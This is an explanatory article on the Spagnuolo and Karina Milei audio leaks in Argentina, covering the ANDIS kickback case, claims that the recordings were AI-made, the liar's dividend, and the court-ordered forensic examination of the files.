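# The Spagnuolo and Karina Milei audio leaks in Argentina and the claim that they were made with AI

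## The leaked recordings and the kickback allegations

The Spagnuolo affair, a corruption scandal in Argentina, began on 19 August 2025, when the streaming channel Carnaval published secretly made recordings of a man describing kickbacks at the National Disability Agency (ANDIS). Argentine media attribute the voice to Diego Spagnuolo, who ran the agency at the time. The man says that Karina Milei, sister and closest aide of President Javier Milei, was among those taking the money. Ten days later Carnaval published a second set of recordings, of a voice attributed to Karina Milei.

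Spagnuolo and the president later blamed artificial intelligence for the kickback recordings, which is why the affair is of interest outside Argentina. It may or may not be a case of the "liar's dividend", the benefit a person gains by calling a genuine recording fake, which is easier to do when convincing fakes exist. The president denies that his sister took kickbacks, no court has found that she did, and the authenticity of the Spagnuolo recordings is still in dispute. Spagnuolo asked the court to exclude them from the case in mid-November 2026, according to Página 12's *Tras el favor de Gendarmería, Spagnuolo pidió excluir los audios* (2026).

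### The people and the company

Spagnuolo got his post through his friendship with Javier Milei. The two met on social media, according to the Buenos Aires Times profile *Diego Spagnolo*, and in 2021 Spagnuolo was 11th on a list of congressional candidates for Milei's new party, La Libertad Avanza. Later that year he offered to represent Milei for free in a lawsuit against four journalists. At the end of 2023 Milei, by then president, put him in charge of ANDIS, which dealt with disability pensions and bought medicines and orthopedic supplies. Spagnuolo's only earlier experience in health was a brief stint in the municipal government of Pilar.

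Karina Milei is general secretary of the presidency. English-language reports often call her chief of staff, though Guillermo Francos was the cabinet chief. She has more power than her title suggests. She managed her brother's 2023 campaign, and AP's *Secret audios, dramatic leaks, spying claims* (2025) reports that she controls his agenda, picks staff for top posts and in effect runs the party. Her brother calls her "El Jefe" (the boss), using the masculine form.

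The voice in the recordings also names Eduardo "Lule" Menem, a nephew of former president Carlos Menem. He is Karina Milei's senior aide and was undersecretary for institutional management. *Lee las últimas noticias sobre el Caso Spagnuolo*, the news site El Destape's running page on the affair, describes the drug distributor at the center of the allegations as linked to another member of the family, Martín Menem, who presides over the Chamber of Deputies. Press accounts of the recordings do not include him in the alleged chain of payments.

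That distributor is Suizo Argentina, a *droguería* (wholesaler) that sold medicines to the state. It belongs to the Kovalivker family. Reports disagree about which Kovalivker owns it, and early ones name Eduardo. The two who matter for the criminal case are the brothers Jonathan and Emmanuel. Petrillo's *Caso ANDIS* identifies them as the company's president and vice-president.

### What the voice describes

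In the alleged scheme, suppliers seeking contracts with ANDIS pay kickbacks on their sales to the state. According to this account, Suizo Argentina sets the prices and conditions, then phones suppliers to tell them what percentage they must return. They bring the cash to Suizo, which takes it to the president's office. *Head of disabled agency sacked after audios allege government corruption* (Buenos Aires Times, 2025) quotes a passage in which the voice imitates a call raising the rate, saying that five percent is no longer enough and "you're going to have to cough up eight."

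Who gets the money is less certain than the headlines suggested, because the speaker is estimating. He says Karina Milei is due "three or four", then settles on three by guessing that her people tell her one of the five points is for "the operation", one is for "me" and three are for her. Since he is imagining someone else's explanation, it is unclear whether "me" means the speaker.

On a contract worth 100 million pesos, the supplier would hand back 5 million at the old rate, of which 3 million would reach Karina Milei if the guess is right. At the new rate it would hand back 8 million. The quoted passages contain no breakdown of the 8 million, so her share might stay at 3 million or grow, and the extra 3 million might go to anyone. A supplier that wants to protect its margin will add the 8 million to its price, in which case the bribe comes out of the disability budget. The voice describes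 this practice in a later clip, saying that suppliers had instructions to raise their prices and deliver the money to the president's office, according to MercoPress' *More audios linking Karina Milei to Andis scandal leaked* (2025).

The usual figure for the monthly total is US$500,000 to US$800,000. It comes from a remark that *What to know about bribery scandal facing the Milei administration* (Buenos Aires Times, 2025) renders as "they take half a million or more per month". Those two sums are exactly five percent and eight percent of US$10 million, so the range may simply be the old and new rates applied to the same monthly volume of contracts, though the match may also be chance. In the newspaper's earlier report, the voice speaks of a "kiosk", a small racket, worth only US$20,000 to US$30,000 a month. Both figures can be right only if the smaller one covers just part of the business,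 and the reporting does not establish whether it does.

The speaker presents himself as a bystander and complains that others are "embezzling the agency" behind his back. He says he warned the president in person that Karina Milei was stealing, and that he has all her WhatsApp messages in case nobody protects him. The clips differ on Lule Menem's role. In the first batch, the speaker says Karina Milei has Menem receive the cash through Suizo; in the later clip, he says Menem is not involved, "but all his people are." The conversations seem to span several months, and a man talking loosely over that time might well contradict himself like this. AP reported that nobody knew who had made the recordings, or when, and that local media dated them from August 2024 onward based on the political events they mention.

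### August 2025

The clips came out in the same week that the Chamber of Deputies voted 172 to 73, on 20 August, to override Milei's veto of a bill declaring a disability emergency. The next day he removed Spagnuolo and the agency's second-in-command, Daniel Garbellini. According to the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación's *Orden del Día Nº 1078* (2025), a set of committee reports on the affair, decree 599/25 ended the two appointments, and decree 601/25 placed ANDIS under a government trustee, the health administrator Alejandro Vilches, for 180 days. The government called the dismissal preventive and accused the opposition of exploiting the matter in an election year. It has since dissolved the agency.

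On Friday 22 August, federal judge Sebastián Casanello ordered 16 raids. The business daily El Cronista reported that police searched two ANDIS offices and the headquarters of Suizo Argentina. According to the Buenos Aires Times, police also caught Emmanuel Kovalivker trying to flee with US$266,000 in envelopes.

Milei said nothing in public about the recordings for about a week. On 27 August, the day Carnaval released further clips, he told a reporter at a campaign event that "everything [Spagnuolo] says is a lie" and that the government would take him to court and prove it. Milei treated the voice as Spagnuolo's and disputed only the truth of the words. Minutes after he spoke, protesters threw stones at his motorcade. The following day, in a speech to business leaders, he called the affair an "operetta" staged by his opponents, according to AP's *Argentina's libertarian president goes on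 defense as a corruption scandal spreads* (2025). Suizo Argentina said it had complied fully with the law. Karina Milei had made no public statement by then.

On 29 August, Carnaval published the second set, two short clips. Carnaval's presenter Mauro Federico called them the tip of the iceberg and said he had some 50 minutes of material. In one clip, a voice attributed to Karina Milei urges colleagues not to fight among themselves and to "stand united". In the other, eight seconds long, the voice says she enters the Casa Rosada, the presidential palace, at eight in the morning and leaves at eleven at night. The content is harmless, but the government was alarmed that someone had apparently recorded it inside the palace. The Buenos Aires Times' *Milei government panics after fresh leak of Karina audio* (2025) reports that the presidential spokesman, Manuel Adorni, wrote that if the clips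 were genuine, it was the first time anyone had recorded an official there.

Karina Milei speaks only in the second release, which contains nothing about bribes or ANDIS. Press accounts often merge the two releases because they came from the same journalist within ten days and she figures in both. The Spagnuolo recordings set off a corruption investigation. In response to the Karina Milei recordings, the Security Ministry filed a criminal complaint about the taping, and a judge then banned the publication of recordings made inside the Casa Rosada. The ban did not cover the Spagnuolo recordings.

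Both releases came during an election campaign. Buenos Aires province, home to more than a third of Argentina's voters, elected local legislators on 7 September, and the Peronist opposition won by a wide margin. Milei's party came first in the national midterms on 26 October.

On 23 September, between the two votes, a majority in two committees of the Chamber of Deputies proposed summoning Karina Milei and the health minister, Mario Lugones, to explain what the recordings described. A dissenting report signed by the deputy Nicolás Mayoraz recommended rejecting the proposal. It argued, without calling the recordings fake, that the summons was premature because no court had yet determined whether they were authentic.

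### The criminal case

The federal prosecutor Franco Picardi opened the investigation within days of the first clips. A lawyer, Gregorio Dalbón, had meanwhile filed a complaint accusing the president, Karina Milei, Lule Menem, Spagnuolo and Eduardo Kovalivker of taking part in a bribery scheme. Such a complaint is a private person's accusation, not a criminal charge.

Casanello indicted Spagnuolo and 18 others on 9 February 2026. An Argentine indictment (*procesamiento*) is a judge's ruling that there is enough evidence to keep pursuing a suspect, and it comes well before any trial. El Cronista reported that Casanello froze more than 200 billion pesos of Spagnuolo's assets but did not order him held in custody. The alleged scheme rigged the price comparisons ANDIS made before buying, so that only a closed group of chosen suppliers could compete. El Cronista names four distributors as the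 main members of that group, and Suizo Argentina is not one of them.

A federal appeals chamber upheld all 19 indictments on 22 September 2026, according to González del Solar's *Causa Andis* (2026) in the daily La Nación. M24Digital's *La Cámara Federal confirmó el procesamiento de Diego Spagnuolo* (2026), the fullest account of the ruling, lists the charges against Spagnuolo as dealings incompatible with public office, aggravated fraud against the state and taking bribes. It adds that the courts regard him as the suspected head of a criminal association. The alleged damage is 30.3 billion pesos, roughly US$20 million at the exchange rate of late 2026. Several defendants had argued that the whole case was void because of where the recordings came from. The judges, Eduardo Farah and Roberto Boico, rejected this argument and pointed to other evidence, including contract documents and seized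 devices.

By then Ariel Lijo had replaced Casanello as the judge in charge. In October he indicted Spagnuolo a second time, along with many businesspeople and former officials, over purchases of orthopedic and other supplies. *Caso Andis* (Grimaldi, 2026) reports that Lijo estimated the loss to the state at 1.85 billion pesos. *Causa ANDIS* (Política Argentina, 2026) reports price differences of more than 7.8 billion, which may be a broader measure.

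Suizo Argentina, the company the voice talks about most, became central to the case only in the third stage, which opened on 3 November 2026. Picardi and a second prosecutor, Sergio Rodríguez, accuse it of capturing the agency by controlling the purchase of expensive medicines, running a cartel with at least 14 other firms and overcharging by up to 4,000 percent. In 15 months it received almost 140 billion pesos from ANDIS, about 30 percent of the agency's spending. These are the prosecution's figures, as reported by Mizrahi (2026) in *ANDIS* for El Destape.

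Before he was questioned, Jonathan Kovalivker asked the court to exclude what police had found in his home and to return about US$70,000, González del Solar (2026) reported in *Un dueño de la droguería Suizo Argentina profundiza la embestida*.

Both brothers appeared in court on 4 November. They took no questions and submitted written statements denying that they belonged to any criminal association. They also asked the court to annul the case, arguing that it had started from illicit and possibly edited recordings. Mizrahi notes that Picardi never relied on the recordings as proof and that they served only as the trigger in the media.

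The recordings and the prosecutors' case both involve Suizo Argentina and payments in return for contracts. But the speaker in the recordings complains that other people are looting his agency, while Spagnuolo is the suspected ringleader in the indictments. No reported charge so far concerns the 3 percent said to go to Karina Milei.

Accounts of the case up to 18 November 2026 do not name Karina Milei among the people charged. The courts had indicted 44 people by that date, according to a later El Destape report by Mizrahi (2026), also headed *ANDIS*, and all 39 people summoned for the third stage came from the business side. Everyone questioned in that stage by then had declined to testify. People close to Pablo Atchabahian, a former ANDIS official whom investigators describe as a lobbyist for Suizo, said he intended to talk when his turn came the following week.

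## Claims that the recordings were made with AI, and the liar's dividend

The legal scholars Chesney and Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" in *Deep Fakes* (2019), a law review article on synthetic audio and video. The article deals mostly with the harm that fakes do when people believe them. The liar's dividend is the reverse problem, in which people stop believing real recordings. Chesney and Citron noted that calling a genuine recording fake becomes more useful as the public learns more about deepfakes.

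A case fits this definition only if the recording is genuine, someone it damages calls it fake, the existence of AI fakes makes the denial plausible, and the denier gains by it. If AI did produce the Spagnuolo recordings, the people who said so were telling the truth and there is no dividend. There is also no dividend if a politician calls a genuine recording a deepfake but persuades nobody, whether voters or a court.

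*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts the idea in terms of probability. A voter comes across a recording that carries no digital signature and has passed whatever check for AI the platform runs. If the recording is in fact genuine, the dividend is the probability the voter should still give to its being fake. By Bayes' rule that is

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

where p is the share of unsigned recordings that the voter believes to be fake, s is the share of fakes that the check catches, and f is the share of genuine recordings that it wrongly flags. Suppose the check catches 80 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 10 percent of genuine recordings. A voter who thinks one unsigned recording in ten is fake should then give the denial about a 2 percent chance of being true. For a voter who thinks half of them are fake, the figure is 18 percent. With no check at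 all, the two figures are simply 10 and 50 percent.

Under this model, secret recordings are especially easy to deny. Leakers have good reason to remove anything that identifies the recording device, so if authentic recordings routinely carry signatures in the future, genuine leaks without them will look more suspicious than they do now. The model is less useful for judging a particular recording, because listeners also know something about the speaker, the subject and how the people involved reacted.

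### What experiments have found

The main evidence on whether the tactic works comes from five survey experiments that Schiff and colleagues ran in the United States in 2021 and 2022, with more than 15,000 adults. Participants read about a real scandal in which a former politician had said something offensive or embarrassing. In two of the experiments, some watched it on video instead. In most of the experiments, some participants saw no reply from the politician. Others saw a reply, written by the researchers, that called the story fake on the grounds that nobody can tell what is true these days or that opponents were trying to smear the politician.

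When participants read about the scandal in text, the politician's claim that the story was fake raised support for the politician by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a modest effect. In the first experiment, the share of participants who said they would not support the politician fell from 44 percent to between 32 and 34 percent. With video, only one of four tests found a gain. The most relevant result for Argentina is that, in an experiment comparing several replies, calling the story fake did better than apologizing but not measurably better than a plain denial. If that holds generally, a politician who has already said "it's a lie" gains little by adding that AI made it.

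Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, doubted that people trusted video as firmly as those results implied. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, genuine footage of one of two American state politicians slurring through a speech. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. Those who read the false claim rated the politician's leadership at about 4.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.0 among those who read the apology. They were also more inclined to think the video was manipulated, but that belief accounted for only about a sixth of the difference in ratings. The experiment didn't test how people would respond if the politician stayed silent or simply denied being drunk, so much of the difference may be due to the apology lowering ratings.

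Neither group of researchers tested audio alone, which is what Carnaval published. The closest evidence is a case from Sudan. In July 2023 the politician Mubarak Ardol responded to a leaked recording of himself and two others by posting that AI had made it, and that it was now easy to imitate anyone's voice, even a dead person's. Mohamed (2026) reports in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* that the recording was genuine, and classifies 105 of the most-liked replies to the post. About 91 percent rejected Ardol's account and 2 percent believed it. Many commenters thought the recording's inside jokes, local slang and overlapping voices were too intricate for AI, while others judged by Ardol's reputation.

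People who reply to a politician's post are not a representative sample of the public, and a recording's intricacy has become weaker evidence that it is real as voice cloning has improved. But Mohamed found that commenters also relied on reputation and politics when the audio really was synthetic. They mostly distrusted a post that carried a cloned voice of Sudan's army chief, yet only about 10 percent of the reasons they gave concerned AI. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* reports a similar pattern among Americans, with partisans more likely to mistake genuine news for fake when it damaged their own side. This suggests that in Argentina, people who already supported Milei would be the most likely to believe a claim that the recordings were made with AI.

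### Four kinds of denial

People who reject a recording may mean different things. They may mean that the speaker said the words but was lying or mistaken, or that whoever recorded him broke the law. They may also mean that someone cut and joined real speech to change its meaning, or that someone generated the recording with AI and the speaker never said the words.

Of the objections to the recordings, only the claim that they were generated with AI depends on AI, though people can now also use AI to edit real recordings. Someone who says the statements in a recording are false doesn't dispute whose voice it is. Complaining about illegal taping comes closer to admitting that the recording is real, because it implies that the conversation took place.

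### What officials said in August and September 2025

The AI explanation appeared almost immediately, but secondhand. On the day of the August raids, El Cronista quoted an unnamed senior source in the Casa Rosada who said Spagnuolo had first told the government that the audio was AI, then that someone had hacked his phone, and had then disappeared. The source was not neutral, and also called Spagnuolo a compulsive liar and insisted that Karina Milei did not talk to him. Other people close to the government told the newspaper that someone had cut and edited the material, and that the clips might come from different conversations.

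Officials who spoke on the record responded differently. On 25 August Lule Menem posted that he could not say whether the recordings were authentic but could vouch for "the absolute falsity of their content." El Cronista reported that the post was shared by the accounts of Javier Milei, the spokesman Manuel Adorni and Karina Milei, who had made no statement of her own. The cabinet chief, Guillermo Francos, told a radio interviewer that whatever Spagnuolo might have said had "no value" for him, according to El Cronista.

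In his own first comment, on 27 August, Milei also denied the content of the recordings. La Voz de San Justo's *Javier Milei sobre los audios de Diego Spagnuolo* (2025) quotes his promise to "prove that he lied," which would be possible only if Spagnuolo had spoken. In a speech the next day, which El Cronista quoted at length, Milei called the affair "a new lie" and listed it with other stories he said his opponents had invented, including that he would legalize the sale of organs. He was now accusing his opponents of lying instead of Spagnuolo, but he still did not dispute that the voice was Spagnuolo's.

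Officials hedged more about the Karina Milei recordings. Adorni began his complaint about taping in the Casa Rosada with "if they are true," and he also called the release part of an orchestrated disinformation campaign. The two complaints are compatible, since someone can select a genuine recording and time its release to mislead. El Cronista reported that Francos said on CNN Radio that the audio "says absolutely nothing."

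After the court ban, El Destape published another clip of a voice attributed to Karina Milei. Martín Menem, the president of the Chamber of Deputies, responded that "in the hypothetical case" that it was real, someone appeared to have recorded it illegally in his offices. El Cronista reported that Milei shared the post and accused a group of journalists of belonging to an illegal spying network.

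In statements under their own names in August and September 2025, these officials called the words on the recordings false, the taping illegal or the timing suspicious. None of them said that AI had produced either set of recordings.

### The AI claim reaches the court

Spagnuolo's defense took up the AI claim in November 2025, when the lawyer Mauricio D'Alessandro joined the team. Until then, his public defender, Florencia Plaza, had argued that the recordings breached his privacy but had not disputed the voice or the content, according to La Nación's *Qué dijo Diego Spagnuolo*. D'Alessandro argued that someone had imitated Spagnuolo's voice with digital tools. He also kept the argument that someone had recorded his client without permission.

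Particle.news' *Milei Calls ANDIS Kickback Audios 'AI Gossip,' Defends His Sister*, an undated summary by a news aggregator, places the president's AI remark in "recent comments in Córdoba and on radio," but names no program or interviewer and does not give the sentence in which he mentioned AI. It is therefore unclear from the summary whether he said AI made the recordings or only that it could have, which is a much weaker claim. The summary also reports that Milei denied that Spagnuolo had ever warned him about kickbacks and called the allegation about his sister's 3 percent silly. By then, two witnesses had told prosecutors that Spagnuolo had described a kickback scheme to them.

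Spagnuolo later repeated the claim as a witness in a different case, the prosecutor Carlos Stornelli's investigation into alleged illegal spying on Karina Milei. Particle.news' *Spagnuolo Testifies at Comodoro Py, Disputes Viral Audios as AI-Altered* mentions his appeal against the February 2026 indictment, so he testified after it. According to that summary, he said that someone had secretly recorded him for months while he ran the agency, and that parts of those tapes were later used in the corruption case. He also said that the recordings in circulation had been fabricated or manipulated with AI. His lawyers pointed to cuts, missing metadata and possible tampering.

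He has different reasons to speak in the two cases. In Stornelli's case he is a possible victim of spying, and his grievance is stronger if he really was taped. In the corruption case he is a defendant, and he benefits if a judge concludes that the voice is not his.

### Which denials can be true together

Three of the four denials are compatible. Someone could have taped Spagnuolo illegally and edited the tapes to make them sound worse, and what he said on them could still have been untrue. The claim that the recordings were wholly synthetic is harder to reconcile with the others. If it were true, nobody taped him illegally or spent months secretly taping him for these recordings, and he could not have lied in them, as Milei had promised to prove he did, because he never said the words.

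The phone hack could explain either real or AI-made recordings, because a thief who copies a phone gets real voice messages to leak and plenty of speech to train a voice clone. The palace source presented the hack as a second story that replaced the first, and did not suggest that Spagnuolo had connected the two.

Someone may have taped Spagnuolo for months, then used AI to change or add words before the clips reached Carnaval. This version is close to his testimony and fits nearly everything he has said. It is a much narrower claim than saying that the recordings are fake, because it accepts that some of the speech is his. Its significance depends on which words were altered. If the added words include the passage about Karina Milei's 3 percent, the recordings are worthless as evidence against her, but very little changes if they only join one sentence to the next.

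The shifting denials do not show that the recordings are genuine. Lawyers routinely argue both that evidence is unlawful and that it is false, and a court may accept either argument. Milei may have believed in August that the voice was Spagnuolo's and changed his mind later. Spagnuolo's position is harder to explain, because he knew whether he had said those things. If the palace source is right, he blamed AI in private within days, yet his defense did not dispute that the voice was his until November. A cautious public defender might well have advised him to wait, since claiming forgery could lead the court to test the recordings.

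### Deepfakes in the 2025 campaigns

Argentines had good reason to find such a claim believable. On 4 August 2025, two weeks before Carnaval released the first clips, the constitutional lawyer Andrés Gil Domínguez asked the federal electoral court in Buenos Aires to order the government to act against election deepfakes, including the unauthorized cloning of voices. He wanted compulsory labels, fast removal and penalties. His main example was the city election of 18 May, when AI videos showed former president Mauricio Macri and the candidate Silvia Lospennato announcing that she was withdrawing.

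The government asked the court to reject the petition on 20 August, the day after the first Spagnuolo clips came out. It argued that it lacked the power to take such measures, that too little time remained before the vote and that the harm was speculative. The federal prosecutor Ramiro González (2025) set out this history in an opinion for the court on 29 September and disagreed with the government. He had no doubt about the risk deepfakes posed to elections and thought the court should take up the petition.

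More fakes followed. OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Spread Political Disinformation in Argentina* (2025) records videos from early September in which Milei and Axel Kicillof, the governor of Buenos Aires province, appear to speak against their own governments. Chequeado's *Quinto panorama anti desinformación de cara a las elecciones legislativas* (2025), a review by an Argentine fact-checking organization, describes a false campaign advertisement in which Milei talks about no longer "throwing money" at pensions and support for disabled people. A few days after the October midterms, a fake audio clip made to sound like a phone call on a radio show had Kicillof blaming former president Cristina Fernández de Kirchner for the defeat.

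Chequeado also debunked a false accusation of AI use. Social media posts claimed that Milei's party had used AI to exaggerate the crowd at a rally in Entre Ríos province, but the pictures were real and unaltered. As with a liar's dividend, people dismissed genuine images as AI, but here the accusers were attacking the party in the pictures. A liar's dividend benefits someone whom genuine evidence would damage.

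Most of the campaign fakes were videos of well-known politicians making public announcements, so they are poor precedents for a series of informal private conversations about suppliers and percentages. The fakes made AI a believable excuse in general, more so in November than in August, but they are not evidence that anyone forged these recordings.

### Coverage, belief and gain

*Agendas mediáticas en la era Milei* (Tello, Arcangeletti and Cecchini Murúa, 2026) tracks coverage of the affair and three other government scandals in 2025. It uses the ten most prominent stories each day on the home pages of each of four news outlets, from 1 January to the midterms on 26 October, for a total of 11,960 items. The amount of coverage rose and fell differently depending on the outlet and the scandal. The study deliberately leaves out audiences, so its data show what editors thought important, not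 what readers believed. Its sample also ends before Spagnuolo's lawyer made the AI claim in court.

In their summary of the affair, Tello and colleagues write that Spagnuolo admits in the recordings that bribes existed, and they do not mention AI. They submitted the article in January 2026, about two months after D'Alessandro made the AI claim. One academic summary is weak evidence, but it suggests that the claim had not yet become a standard part of the story.

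A poll could measure the AI claim's effect on the public only if it asked separately whether people think the voice is Spagnuolo's and whether they think he was telling the truth. Someone who accepts the voice but not the story agrees with Milei's August denial, which did not rely on the recordings being made with AI. Spagnuolo himself stood to gain a ruling that kept the recordings out of his case, rather than a change in public opinion. His lawyer made the AI claim in court after the midterms, and Spagnuolo was not running for office.

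## What the evidence shows about authenticity

The recordings raise four separate questions: whether the voice is Spagnuolo's, whether AI generated the speech, whether someone edited the files, and whether what the speaker says about kickbacks is true. Forensic experts examined the files for the court in 2026, but they did not compare the voice with Spagnuolo's, and they disagreed about whether they could have.

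### Voice comparison and the likelihood ratio

In forensic voice comparison, an expert measures how closely a disputed voice resembles a known sample of the suspect's, and how common that degree of resemblance is among other people. Two men of the same age from the same city may sound much alike, so resemblance alone proves little. Many experts therefore report the result as a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(E | same speaker) / P(E | different speakers)

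E is the evidence, meaning the measured similarities and differences. A ratio of 100 means that this evidence is 100 times more probable if Spagnuolo is the speaker than if someone else is. It does not mean there is a 99 percent chance that he is the speaker, because that chance also depends on the other evidence. The judge combines the two by multiplying the odds from the other evidence by the likelihood ratio.

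Suppose a judge thinks the odds are 3 to 1 that the voice is Spagnuolo's, a probability of 75 percent. A likelihood ratio of 100 raises the odds to 300 to 1, or 99.7 percent, while a ratio of 1/100 lowers them to 3 to 100, or about 3 percent. If the test is inconclusive, or the laboratory never runs it, the ratio is 1, so the judge stays at 75 percent and a more skeptical judge who started at 20 percent stays there too.

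However, the reason a test fails can be evidence. If forgers re-recorded 60 percent of their fakes to hide the forgery, and leakers re-recorded 30 percent of genuine tapes to protect themselves, signs of re-recording would lower the first judge's odds that the tape is genuine from 3 to 1 to 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60 percent. These rates are invented, and if leakers re-record as often as forgers do, signs of re-recording don't change the odds.

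Even a strong match would not settle whether AI was involved. Voice comparisons usually test whether some other person is speaking, and a match would count heavily against an impersonator. It would count hardly at all against a good AI clone, which would also resemble Spagnuolo's voice.

### What re-recording changes

Re-recording means playing a recording through a loudspeaker and capturing it with a second device. The loudspeaker weakens some frequencies, the room adds echo and the second microphone adds noise. The new file also carries the second device's technical data instead of the original device's.

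Re-recording speech makes the calibration of voice comparison software less reliable. The software produces a similarity score, which a laboratory can turn into a likelihood ratio only if it knows how often such scores occur for the same speaker and for different speakers. If the laboratory learned those frequencies from ordinary phone recordings, re-recorded speech may score too low even when the speaker is the same. The laboratory can recalibrate by re-recording known voices in a similar way, but it has to guess at the equipment and the room.

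Re-recording also makes edits harder to trace. If someone joins two passages and re-records the result, the new file is technically continuous and lacks most of the traces that editing software leaves. A jump in the background noise can survive because it is part of the sound, but pausing and restarting a recorder can cause a similar jump.

Re-recording can also hide synthetic speech. Müller, Kawa, Choong and colleagues (2025), in *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection*, re-recorded speech with 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone and tested six open-source detectors. The best detector's error rate rose from 4.7 to 18.2 percent, at the setting where it misses fakes and flags real speech at the same rate. Retraining it to account for room acoustics lowered the rate only to 11 percent. At an error rate of 4.7 percent, the detector is about 20 times as likely to pass real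 speech as to pass a fake, but at 18.2 percent it is only 4.5 times as likely.

### The court orders an examination

Lawyers for Spagnuolo and for Jonathan, Emmanuel and Eduardo Kovalivker asked Casanello to annul the recordings and everything that followed from them. He refused, but the federal appeals chamber overturned his decision two to one, according to La Voz de San Justo. Judges Martín Irurzun and Roberto Boico noted that the press reports behind the investigation had drawn on the same disputed recordings. Nobody had yet established how the recordings were obtained, or whether they had been edited or made with AI. The judges ordered expert tests before any new ruling.

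Eduardo Farah dissented, arguing that the recordings were plausible enough to justify an investigation because they contained details investigators could check. His argument does not depend on whose voice it is, since an anonymous tip with such details could also justify an investigation. Irurzun and Boico were concerned with where the recordings came from, and even an accurate recording can be made illegally.

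After taking over the case, Lijo revived the examination in July 2026. He ordered Gendarmería, a federal security force with its own forensic laboratory, to compare the voice with an undisputed sample of Spagnuolo's. Spagnuolo refused to provide one, and his lawyers argued that the order would force him to incriminate himself. Lijo rejected the argument on 13 July, as El Litoral's *La Justicia rechazó suspender los peritajes de los audios atribuidos a Spagnuolo* (2026) reports. He reasoned that the right against self-incrimination protects what a person states, while a voice is biometric data like a fingerprint. The prosecutor, Picardi, proposed using four of Spagnuolo's recent media interviews instead.

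D'Alessandro, Spagnuolo's lawyer, told the news channel TN that the recordings were fake. He added that accepting the examination would mean giving up the argument that someone had obtained them illegally.

Mauro Federico, the Carnaval presenter, gave Picardi the files on a USB drive when he testified on 28 August 2025. Gendarmería's experts opened the sealed envelope on 26 August 2026 and found 58 audio files. iProfesional's *Audios de ANDIS* (2026) reports that Spagnuolo, Suizo Argentina and the lobbyist Miguel Ángel Calvete each appointed experts to take part. Picardi brought in five experts from DATIP, the technical investigation office of the public prosecution service.

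Days later the defense asked Lijo to stop the work. It said the prosecutors had accepted the drive without listing its contents or computing a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a file. It also said the drive had not reached the court until 14 July 2026, and that nothing showed its files matched the published recordings. It wanted the experts to examine only what the press had published. Lijo refused on 7 September, according to El Litoral. He said the defense had known which material the experts would study, had appointed its own expert and had proposed extra questions.

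The defense had a point about the missing hash, because one from August 2025 would have let anyone check that the files had not changed since Federico handed them over. But a hash could not show whether the files were forged before then, when a forger would most likely have done the work. The clips that Carnaval broadcast can also be compared with a public copy from August 2025, but no such copy exists for the unpublished files.

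### The government announces a result

On 29 October, two weeks before the laboratory filed its report, the Casa Rosada issued a communiqué about the findings. El Día's *Versiones cruzadas por los audios de Spagnuolo en el caso Andis* reports that, according to the communiqué, Gendarmería could not determine that the recordings were authentic, had found signs of re-recording and cuts, and could not rule out AI. The communiqué also mentioned a break in the chain of custody, the documented history of who has held the evidence and whether anyone could have changed it.

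Court sources told El Día that "there are no conclusions from Gendarmería." In *El Gobierno difunde supuestos resultados de un peritaje no presentado*, Cappiello (2026) reported for La Nación that nobody had signed a report and that the government was using the supposed results to maintain that the recordings were false.

Some newsrooms presented the inconclusive result as a finding against authenticity. La Prensa's *Causa ANDIS* (2026) stated in its headline that the examination had determined that the recordings "are not authentic," but its first sentence reported only that Gendarmería could not confirm that they were. El Ancasti's *Un peritaje de Gendarmería determinó que los audios de Spagnuolo* and San Juan 8's *Peritajes determinaron que los audios de Spagnuolo en la causa de ANDIS* had almost the same headline, though San Juan 8's subheading mentioned that technical limits had prevented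 a definitive conclusion. Perfil's *Causa ANDIS* (2026), published the same morning, accurately reported that the examination "could not determine" whether the recordings were authentic. An inconclusive test provides no evidence either way, but a reader who saw only the other headlines would have taken it as strong evidence against authenticity.

The communiqué was broadly accurate about what the laboratory had failed to establish. But the accounts of it in El Día and in M24Digital's *Gendarmería no pudo validar los audios atribuidos a Spagnuolo* (2026) list only findings that cast doubt on the recordings and omit the signs of natural speech that the signed report later described. The president's office also had the results before the laboratory filed them with the court. Gendarmería answers to the Security Ministry, and so to the president, whose sister the voice on the recordings accuses.

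### What Gendarmería found

Gendarmería filed its 74-page report on 12 November. Its experts had initially rejected 43 of the 58 files because of their length and accepted 14 for further analysis, according to M24Digital's *Gendarmería no pudo confirmar que los audios sean de Spagnuolo* (2026), which leaves one file unaccounted for. El Destape's Franco Mizrahi reports that 15 files were good enough for a voice comparison, which would account for all 58.

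The experts did not attempt to compare the voice in the recordings with Spagnuolo's, and wrote that it "was not possible to establish" whether the speech was his. The 14 files showed signs of re-recording, and the laboratory had not calibrated its speaker identification software for such material. The experts considered working without the software but concluded that listening alone did not meet the standard for forensic comparison, as quoted in La Capital's *Causa Andis* (2026).

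The experts found abrupt breaks in the sound, sudden changes in background noise and "possible cut points," but could not identify the type of edit or the technique. Preliminary findings had leaked two months earlier, when the experts had examined only the eight longest files. According to Diario Panorama's *Caso ANDIS* (2026), judicial sources told the news site Infobae that some cuts seemed intended to remove the other speaker and keep the voice attributed to Spagnuolo. A few fragments of other voices remained. According to the same account, someone may have joined pieces of separate conversations to sound like a single sentence.

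A leaker who wanted to hide who made the tapes would have good reason to remove the other speaker. Much of what Spagnuolo said could remain unchanged after that edit, although his answers might mean something else without the questions. Joining separate conversations, however, could create a statement that he never made. The final report did not determine whether any edit had changed the meaning.

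The experts checked five files and found no anomaly specific to a synthetic voice. They described pauses, breathing and changes of speed and intonation typical of human speech. But they said they had no validated forensic tool for ruling out voice cloning, so they left that possibility open. El Diario Paraná's *El peritaje de Gendarmería en ANDIS no pudo confirmar la voz* (2026) correctly reports that the examination did not prove that the recordings were fake or made with AI.

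The lack of AI traces is modest evidence that a person really spoke. It is limited because the five files are a small part of the material, re-recording may have removed any traces, and modern voice clones can reproduce pauses and breaths. But political pressure is unlikely to explain the finding, since it came from a laboratory under the executive branch and did not support the president's claim.

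### The dissent by the prosecution's experts

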